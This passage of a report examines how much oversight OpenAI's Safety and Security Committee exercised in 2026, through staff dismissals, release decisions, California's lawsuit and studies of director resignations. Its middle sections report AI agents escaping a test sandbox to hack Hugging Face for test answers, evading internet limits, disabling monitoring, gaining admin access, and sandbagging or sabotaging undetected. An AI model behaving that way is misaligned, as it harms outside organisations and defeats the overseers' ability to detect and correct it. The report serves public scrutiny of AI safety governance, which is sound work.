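Robinson's criticism is strong evidence about OpenAI's pace, because few people had a better view of its launches, but it is weaker evidence about the SSC. According to press reports, he complained about the company's speed and overconfidence, not about managers keeping test results from directors. The committee could have received accurate reports on all 12 launches and been less worried by them than he was.

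Robinson's departure deprived the committee of some expertise while OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. He could have told the committee what the drafters meant by the framework's vaguer phrases and whether new wording weakened them. The other drafters may still be at OpenAI, but the committee would have to know whom to ask.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October, the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on problems that the SSC needs to understand. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Korbak had also studied why this was getting harder with Astra, OpenAI's most capable line of models. Wang helped run the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that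 a system is safe enough to use.

The dismissals followed a search for a leak. In September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a new model design that improves performance but makes a model's reasoning harder to see. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find its source. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report.

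The researchers say they received no written explanation. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them come from their public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and from posts and interviews quoted in the press, including in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
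|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Talking to METR was his job, because he was its main technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Jasmine Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, had asked for the access to end, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

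All three deny leaking to The Information. They say the article hurt their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for designs that people cannot monitor. Balesni claimed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In the full note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they insisted that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but did not publicly say what it was.

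Some evidence favours OpenAI. AI companies have an ordinary commercial reason to protect their model designs, and Anthropic also told its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and there are no reports that the company dismissed anyone for signing. If OpenAI had simply wanted to silence critics, it could have dismissed many other people.

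The researchers' account also has support. OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates for monitoring and outside scrutiny on the same day and would not put its reasons in writing. It says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but if Wang's account is complete, it dismissed her for one. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is complete, because the company has published no evidence.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, the dismissals could make it harder for the SSC to learn what staff know. Their former colleagues know that close contact with outsiders preceded the dismissals, but may not know which contact broke the rules, so a cautious employee could say less to everyone. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a post on X in which Wang said she was worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".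 Employees who are afraid to talk to auditors may be just as reluctant to talk to directors.

### Did anyone answer the letter?

The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council, because these groups had "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". It made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors in the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to limit their access.
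2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and it and other developers should not adopt designs that reduce this ability while they still rely on it for safety.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside organisations, with clear rules on what staff may share.

None of the three bodies is known to have answered publicly, and the responses came from management instead. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* relays TechCrunch's report that OpenAI at first gave no formal response and shared a memo from a research leader. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the research leader told staff in the memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. The note of 9 October also came from OpenAI's research leaders.

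It is easy for OpenAI to express support for the recommendations, and thezvi argues that it would have done so whether or not it meant to follow them. He suggests that clear rules on working with outside organisations would be an early test of whether it does mean to follow them. He also accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain the dismissals in public.

The SSC may have replied privately, or asked management for the investigation's findings. Its members don't manage OpenAI's staff, and commenting on three people's employment could have created legal trouble. But the committee could have told employees, without discussing the dismissals, that they could still bring safety concerns to it. Only the committee could have made that offer credibly, because the staff who needed reassurance were worried about management.

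Even before the dismissals, in September, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after those incidents.

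### Which departures had a safety reason?

Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson all said publicly that they left because of how OpenAI handled safety. The three researchers dismissed in October disagree with OpenAI about the reason for their dismissal.

Heidecke is part of a larger group whose reasons for leaving are not known. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI also lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had been there less than a year, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team before becoming chief futurist. Tom's Guide notes that these exits were close together, but warns that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence.

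Mint listed ten prominent departures from OpenAI in 2026 before Robinson's, and seven of those people worked outside safety, in areas such as revenue, operations, marketing and robotics. Heidecke, Bakalar and Achiam could have left for the same ordinary reasons as some of those seven.

The reason for a departure does not reliably show how much information the SSC loses. Heidecke made no known complaint, but his exit removed the manager in charge of the safety tests. Leike made a serious complaint, but he left before the committee existed, so it lost no information. A protest can even give directors information, because people who have resigned can describe problems they might not have raised while they needed the job.

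### How can staff reach the committee?

It is unclear whether employees' reports under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns go straight to the SSC or management decides what to pass on. It is also unclear whether managers take part in the regular contact that OpenAI promised between the committee and safety staff.

Staff have wanted a better way to raise concerns for years. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* summarises a June 2024 open letter, signed by seven former and four current OpenAI employees, that asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards and for protection against retaliation. OpenAI's directors had recently missed a chance to offer something similar during the outside review of Sam Altman's dismissal. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reports that the review gave employees no confidential way to share information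 with the investigators.

Balesni says he discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported it. This is the clearest public sign that a safety researcher could reach directors informally. He doesn't name the board members, so they may not have been on the SSC. If they were, OpenAI dismissed someone who had been telling the committee about one of its most important safety problems.

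OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He too says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board, and that the document he had shared with outside researchers was harmless. He and Balesni could both be wrong about why OpenAI fired them, but an employee deciding whether to contact a director will probably have heard both stories and has no published rule to weigh against them.

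Christiano may make it easier for safety staff to talk to the committee, because they can explain their worries to him in technical terms. But he joined the committee only three weeks before the dismissals, so he had little time to build trust with the staff.

The SSC could recover some of what it loses by interviewing safety staff when they leave, without managers present. Robinson could tell it which launches had worried him, and Korbak could explain why the newest models are harder to monitor. Neither has a job at OpenAI to protect anymore, but former employees may still owe the company confidentiality, so the committee would need OpenAI to confirm in writing that they can speak freely to the committee.

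## Has OpenAI's committee ever stopped or delayed a model?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally asked for delays, according to its chair, Zico Kolter, but it is not known to have stopped a particular model. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice, slowed down one model and reportedly shelved another. OpenAI attributed the summer's decisions to an unspecified "we" in its posts, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

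### The review of o1

The oldest and clearest public example of the SSC reviewing a named model involves o1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI wrote in its September 2024 update on safety practices that the committee and the full board had reviewed o1's safety assessment. OpenAI mentioned no delay and no changes requested by either body.

This review is weak evidence about the independent committee. OpenAI released the first version of o1 on 12 September, three days before the board adopted the written consent that gave the SSC its authority over releases. Altman and the five staff members were therefore probably still on the committee when it reviewed o1, and that committee could only make recommendations. The board, where Altman also had a vote, could have stopped the launch.

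### What Kolter has said about delays

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The interview took place a week after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had made the SSC a central part of their agreements with OpenAI.

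Kolter's word "request" is weaker than the language of the California memorandum, which lets the committee require safeguards and halt releases. He may only have been polite, since management can hardly refuse a request from a body that can halt the launch. But the word would also fit a committee that relies on persuasion and leaves the decision to management. Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

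He was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified that the SSC had formally asked for delays. This is the best evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. It is not publicly known which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI agreed to all of them. Getting another week of testing is useful, but it is much easier than holding back a model that management is determined to launch.

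Kolter also told O'Brien that the committee's work goes well beyond catastrophic risks and includes chatbots' effects on mental health. The parents of a California teenager had already sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2026, eight states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters. OpenAI said it had built in protections for children. The SSC's role in approving the models in these cases is not public either.

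Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter in 2025, particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought OpenAI's new commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but could also be just "words on paper". Kolter's later testimony reflects well on the committee, though the committee has still not announced any staff.

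### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, KQED reported. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not publicly named the other, which it had not released and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

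OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the attack. Researchers have good reason to test models without those safeguards, to learn what a model can do if the safeguards fail, but they then depend on the test environment to contain it. OpenAI has said it learned that containment had failed only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

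Managers who did not know that agents had escaped could not have told the SSC, so the attack is not evidence that the committee saw a danger and ignored it. But the SSC's task includes overseeing the safety processes for developing models, and one of those processes failed badly. Even without knowing about a particular escape, directors could ask how staff would detect one.

OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. At that rate, a similar test before July would probably have revealed the problem. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a technical committee could reasonably have asked what a model does when it can't solve its task honestly.

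### The August pauses

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next flagship model. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for how models behave. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls.

OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

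By 10 August OpenAI had slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, Jackson Chen (2026) reported for Engadget in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*. The company also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Under those safeguards, an automated monitor alerts people who can stop a task. People far below the board therefore make many of the decisions to stop a model, and part-time directors could not reasonably make them.

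Directors could decide when a major training run restarts. A pause straight after a public disaster is fairly easy to justify, but restarting requires someone to judge that the new safeguards are good enough. In its post, OpenAI used "we" for both decisions and did not mention the SSC or the board. The committee may have required its approval for the restart, although it is uncertain whether its powers cover training.

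### The release of Astra

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

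OpenAI had already strengthened Astra's safeguards and restarted the large training run when it announced that the model was Critical, the designation that triggers the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development. This order is defensible because OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since August. But the public learned that Astra had reached the Critical threshold only after OpenAI had largely decided how to respond.

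OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking capabilities. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that at this level of capability "safety has to become our top priority".

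OpenAI had good evidence for going ahead. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra did not try to attack the surrounding systems. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older model.

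But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence in case the model misbehaved. To release Astra, someone had to decide that its better behaviour made up for the weaker monitoring.

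The SSC is well placed to examine a judgement like this one. Managers had spent weeks improving the safeguards and wanted to launch, while the committee could ask how much of the evidence for good behaviour came from tests that resembled the model's training. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to explain how the tests related to training, and added that finding no failures in them did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The committee may have discussed these limits before the launch, or it may have approved the release without discussing them.

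Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nor its safety overview names who approved Astra's release. Сизов, drawing on TechCrunch, used Astra as an example of a model whose release was up to the SSC. If that is right, the committee at least chose not to stop it. Paul Christiano had no vote because he joined the committee six days after the release.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped the run. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models.

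On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for being much better at staying within scope than GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the SSC has blocked any release, GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely one. OpenAI abandoned a planned launch for a safety reason, and the committee has the power to force such a decision. But OpenAI's leadership can also hold back a model by itself, and it had good reason to do so because a second agent had escaped its limits and California was already investigating the first attack. The SSC is not known to have ordered OpenAI to abandon the launch. Christiano had joined less than three weeks before the report, but the timing alone is very weak evidence that he was involved.

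### The record, decision by decision

| Date | Model | Outcome | Who decided, on the public record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 | Released | The SSC and the board reviewed its safety assessment | OpenAI's September 2024 update |
| By May 2026 | Not publicly clear | Formal requests for delays | The SSC made the requests; OpenAI's answers are not publicly clear | Kolter's testimony |
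| After July 2026 | Unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack | Deactivated | OpenAI, nobody named | Fortune |
| August 2026 | Astra and other advanced models | Some training paused for two weeks | "We" | OpenAI |
| 28 August 2026 | Future versions of Astra | Large training run restarted | "We" | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Designated Critical in cybersecurity | "We" | OpenAI |
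| 3 September 2026 | Astra | Released in stages | "We" | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | Training, testing and tool-using work paused | OpenAI | Press Trust of India |
| Reported 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal |

### What does the silence show?

OpenAI's accounts of its biggest decisions leave out the SSC, but that doesn't show that the committee did nothing in 2026. A committee can do most of its work by asking for changes before a launch. Suppose the SSC tells managers that it will not accept Astra without better monitoring. They add the monitoring, the launch goes ahead, and OpenAI announces that "we" have strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI could have published the same announcement if managers had added the monitoring without any input from the committee.

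The lack of reported interventions is weak evidence that the committee is idle if most interventions stay private. Suppose the committee is equally likely to be active, intervening in every launch, or idle, never intervening, and that one in ten interventions becomes public. After one launch with no reported intervention, the chance that the committee is active falls only from 50% to about 47%, and after five such launches to about 37%. If half of all interventions became public, five such launches would cut the chance to about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but Kolter's refusal to discuss past cases suggests that the committee's interventions rarely become public.

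OpenAI had a good reason to mention the SSC in September 2026. It was releasing its most dangerous model so far, weeks after its agents had attacked another company, and it could have reassured people by saying that independent directors had examined the evidence. It had told the public about the committee's review of o1, a far less capable model. Not mentioning the committee this time is some evidence that it played a smaller part than its formal powers suggest.

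There is also an innocent explanation. OpenAI was under legal pressure by then. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack. Any statement about what the committee had reviewed would have raised questions about what it had known in July, so a cautious lawyer might have removed it.

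The SSC can also influence decisions without intervening. Managers who expect it to object may add a safeguard or postpone a launch before they brief it. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can operate other software, and says this takes a significant amount of computing power. Managers may have thought the monitoring was worthwhile regardless of the committee, or they may have expected the committee to insist on it. In the second case, the committee would deserve some of the credit, but its influence would not appear in its minutes.

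Kolter's testimony makes it unlikely that the committee has been completely idle. It is less clear whether the SSC has ever insisted on something expensive that management opposed. His silence about the 2026 incidents does not help answer this, because he had already cited confidentiality in declining to discuss the committee's decisions. Members can speak about risks in general, as Christiano did at length on the day he joined, but he had not yet taken part in any decisions he would have to keep confidential.

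### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Reuters reported that it was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The suit against the Foundation matters for the SSC because the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He blames the company's culture and claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. A large part of the SSC's job is to oversee how OpenAI follows its safety policies, so this claim reflects on the committee even if Bonta did not intend it to.

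Bonta also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI's monitoring was at fault and nobody could have warned the SSC. If managers noticed the signs and carried on, either they did not tell the SSC or it knew and failed to act.

The best-known number in the lawsuit comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but others sound serious, including an alleged intrusion into non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and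 a case in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

The complaint also covers OpenAI's more recent disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both make the decision to rely on monitoring for Astra look riskier than it did in September, although OpenAI had already warned about the trend when it released the model.

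California claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or misleading business practices, partly by overstating how safely it tested its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently. The requested court orders are probably more important. They would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

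Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, in which OpenAI made its commitments about the SSC to Bonta. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum or the committee. This may be a practical choice, because the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public and endangered other people's computers without proving how far the committee's powers extend into training.

The complaint seems to quote one of the SSC's members without naming him. Bonta attributes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" to current and former OpenAI employees. The words match Christiano's statement on joining the committee. He is a former employee, but by then he was also a director of the Foundation, one of the two organisations Bonta was suing.

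Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If an attorney general with subpoenas could not get a full account, the SSC may not have one either. Its part-time directors have fewer ways to force an answer, though the company may be far more open with its own board than with a government that might sue it.

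OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

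Other AI companies have also disclosed agents breaking out of their tests, which supports Pusateri's point about the industry. Reuters adds that companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But incidents at other companies do not refute the allegation that OpenAI overlooked warnings about its own agents.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask what the SSC knew before July and how it responded. Kolter would not tell a reporter in 2025 whether the SSC had ever intervened, but six months later he testified that it had asked for delays.

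## What can an outsider infer when someone leaves?

Outsiders can learn very little about a safety committee from an unexplained departure. They can learn much more from a resignation in protest, but directors resign that way so rarely that a lack of such resignations is not reassuring. A departure can also weaken the committee even when it reveals nothing about the committee's work. For example, a member who leaves because of illness may have been the only one who understood the test results.

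### How strong is the evidence?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, helps to separate strong evidence from weak. In its odds form it is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Prior odds are the odds before the news, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the claim is true divided by the probability of the news if the claim is false. News that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

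Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's oversight is weak, meaning its safety committee would not stop a dangerous launch that management wanted. The outsider then estimates how likely certain events are in a given year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Event | Chance if oversight is weak | Chance if oversight is sound | Likelihood ratio | New estimate that oversight is weak |
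|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member leaves for a reason clearly unrelated to the company | 10% | 10% | 1 | 30% |
| A member leaves without explanation | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 36% |
| A member resigns in protest | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 81% |
| Nobody resigns in protest | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 29% |

After the unexplained exit, the posterior odds are 0.43 × 1.33 = 0.57, a probability of 36%. After the protest, they are 0.43 × 10 = 4.3, a probability of 81%.

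A protest is strong evidence of weak oversight because it is ten times as likely under weak oversight as under strong oversight, though unlikely under either. A year without a protest barely changes the estimate, since most weak committees would also have none that year.

The 81% depends heavily on how often people resign in protest from a committee that works well. Someone might resign after losing a fair argument about how much risk to accept. If the chance of such a resignation were 2% a year instead of 0.5%, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and a protest resignation would raise the estimate to only 52%. The stated reason therefore matters a lot. A member who says managers withheld test results gives much better evidence of weak oversight than one who says colleagues were too relaxed about the results.

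When several people leave, the ratios can be multiplied only if the exits were independent of one another. Three independent, unexplained exits with a ratio of 1.33 each would raise the estimate from 30% to about 50%. If one reorganisation prompted all three, they are closer to a single piece of evidence. This is a reason for caution about the cluster of staff exits from OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

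### Was Altman's exit evidence of real reform?

Sam Altman's exit from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was necessary for the committee to be independent of management, but it is weak evidence of reform. A company that wanted only to look independent would probably have removed him too, because his membership was the most obvious problem and he gave up little by leaving. He remained chief executive and a director.

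Suppose an outsider in September 2024 thought real and cosmetic reform equally likely, and that a real reform had a 99% chance of removing Altman from the committee, while a cosmetic one had a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so his exit raises the probability of real reform from 50% to only 52%. If he had stayed, the ratio would have been 1 to 10, and the probability would have dropped to about 9%. These numbers are also invented, but the asymmetry does not depend on the exact values. His staying would have been strong evidence against real reform, because even a cosmetic reform would probably have removed him.

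Better evidence would be something a company would avoid if its reform were only for show, usually because it is expensive or limits what managers can do. The formal requests for delays that Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, described under oath are therefore more informative than the list of members.

### What happened at ordinary companies

Too few people have left AI safety committees for statistical analysis, but researchers have studied thousands of director departures at listed American companies. In the largest of these studies, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) counted 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010.

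Most of those departures were easy to predict, especially from the director's age, since many boards make directors retire at around 70. The researchers built a statistical model of who would leave, based on age, attendance, other jobs, the company's performance and similar factors. They called a departure a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was more than 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises.

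They then checked whether something bad happened to the company in the next 12 months.

| Event in the next 12 months | How often it happened overall | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders file a class action alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Share price falls unusually far in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
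| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points |

Departures that were expected under the model did not predict any increase. Over the following year, the companies with surprise departures also had returns roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month lower than companies that lost no independent director.

The increases are real but small. An increase from 18.8% to about 22% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2, a little lower than the invented ratio of 1.33 for an unexplained exit. A ratio of 1.2 would raise an estimate of 30% to about 34%. Most companies that unexpectedly lost a director had no such event in the following year.

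Fahlenbrach and colleagues also tested whether the departures caused the trouble or directors left because they saw it coming. They examined 124 deaths of independent directors, because a director who dies has not left to escape a scandal. If losing a director caused the damage, bad events should have become more common after deaths too. The researchers found no clear increase overall and concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble. The test is not decisive, because the sample was small and the estimates were imprecise. For sudden falls in the share price, they could not rule out that the departure itself did harm.

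Public resignations seem to be stronger evidence than quiet ones. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) compared 52 announced resignations of outside directors between 1990 and 2003 with 52 departures that were not announced in the financial press. In half of the announcements, the directors said they were busy or had health or family reasons. Dewally and Peck classed the other half as conflicts, such as uncooperative management or an investigation by regulators. They included directors who gave no reason in this group, partly because investors reacted badly to their silence.

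Over three days, the conflict announcements reduced share prices by an average of 3.1% relative to the change expected from the overall market's movement. The "busy" announcements had no clear effect. Directors in the conflict group were more likely to have sat on the audit or pay committee, and they tended to leave weaker boards, with fewer outsiders and a chief executive who was also chair. Their companies' profits had recently fallen, and there were signs that managers had made the accounts look better than they should.

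More of the companies in the conflict group then changed their top managers, and their shares beat the market over the next six months. Dewally and Peck think public criticism forced the remaining directors to act. They accept that the shares might have recovered anyway after a bad period, or that the director who left had been blocking the changes. Seven companies in the group later left the stock exchange, two of them after filing for bankruptcy.

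Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied directors' departures caused by disputes. According to a University of Alabama article about an earlier draft (Gerdes, *Boardroom Brawls*), they found about 1,100 resignations with a letter from the director and attributed 181 to a dispute. Share prices fell significantly when the disputes became public, and fell further when the person leaving was a company insider. The companies performed poorly for up to a year beforehand and up to a year afterwards, and were more likely than others to lose their stock exchange listing.

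If a company was performing poorly before a dispute, it is harder to tell what investors learned from the resignation, because those who had seen profits fall already had some reason to worry. Similarly, if a member of a safety committee resigns after a public accident, outsiders already know that something has gone wrong.

### What listed companies must disclose

The SEC, the American stock market regulator, requires listed companies to report important events on Form 8-K. Item 5.02 covers changes of directors and senior officers. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose the disagreement, normally within four business days.

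Until 2004, a company had to disclose a dispute with a departing director only if the director wrote a letter about it and asked the company to publish the letter. Since 23 August 2004, Gerdes explains, a company has had to disclose the dispute if one of its officers knows it was the reason for the departure. The SEC had proposed this stricter rule in 1978 but weakened it after companies objected, then returned to it after the Enron scandal.

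The rule produces very few disclosures. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov examined filings from 2016 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The companies attributed only four of 3,825 resignations (about 0.1%) to a disagreement. In those cases, the dispute had usually become public before the filing.

Disagreements are surely more common than that. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company's filing cited no disagreement, but later news reports described his objections to its spending on the "metaverse". Keren Bar-Hava and colleagues found in *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (2021) that departing directors tend to give harmless reasons that nobody can check. Investors react negatively to such resignations, but less than the companies' later performance would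 justify.

Eckstein and Granov give several reasons for the silence. Other companies may see an outspoken director as a troublemaker and not offer a board seat. Directors often like their colleagues and don't want to expose them to lawsuits. Directors also hold shares that would lose value if they criticised the company. In 2013 a Delaware court raised the possibility that directors who resign from a troubled company could be personally liable for abandoning their duties. That risk doesn't depend on a stock market listing, so it could also worry directors of private companies.

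An outsider should therefore give more weight to a reason that can be checked. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2024 for a government job that conflicted with the role, and outsiders can confirm that he took the job. "Other commitments" is a less convincing reason when there is no visible new job. Even a true reason may not be the only one, since someone who is unhappy on a committee is more likely to accept an offer elsewhere.

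Even if every AI developer were listed, the disclosure rule would cover only some of the people who oversee safety, because it applies only to directors of the listed company. If OpenAI Group PBC listed its shares, the rule would apply to the three SSC members on its board, but not to Kolter or Christiano, who are directors only of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. If Anthropic listed, the rule would not apply to the trustees of its trust. A director who gave up a safety committee seat in protest but stayed on the board would also not trigger the rule.

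### Why people at private developers stay quiet

A private company has no similar duty to tell the public why a director left, so outsiders depend on what the director is willing and able to say. Contracts can restrict the director's speech in different ways.

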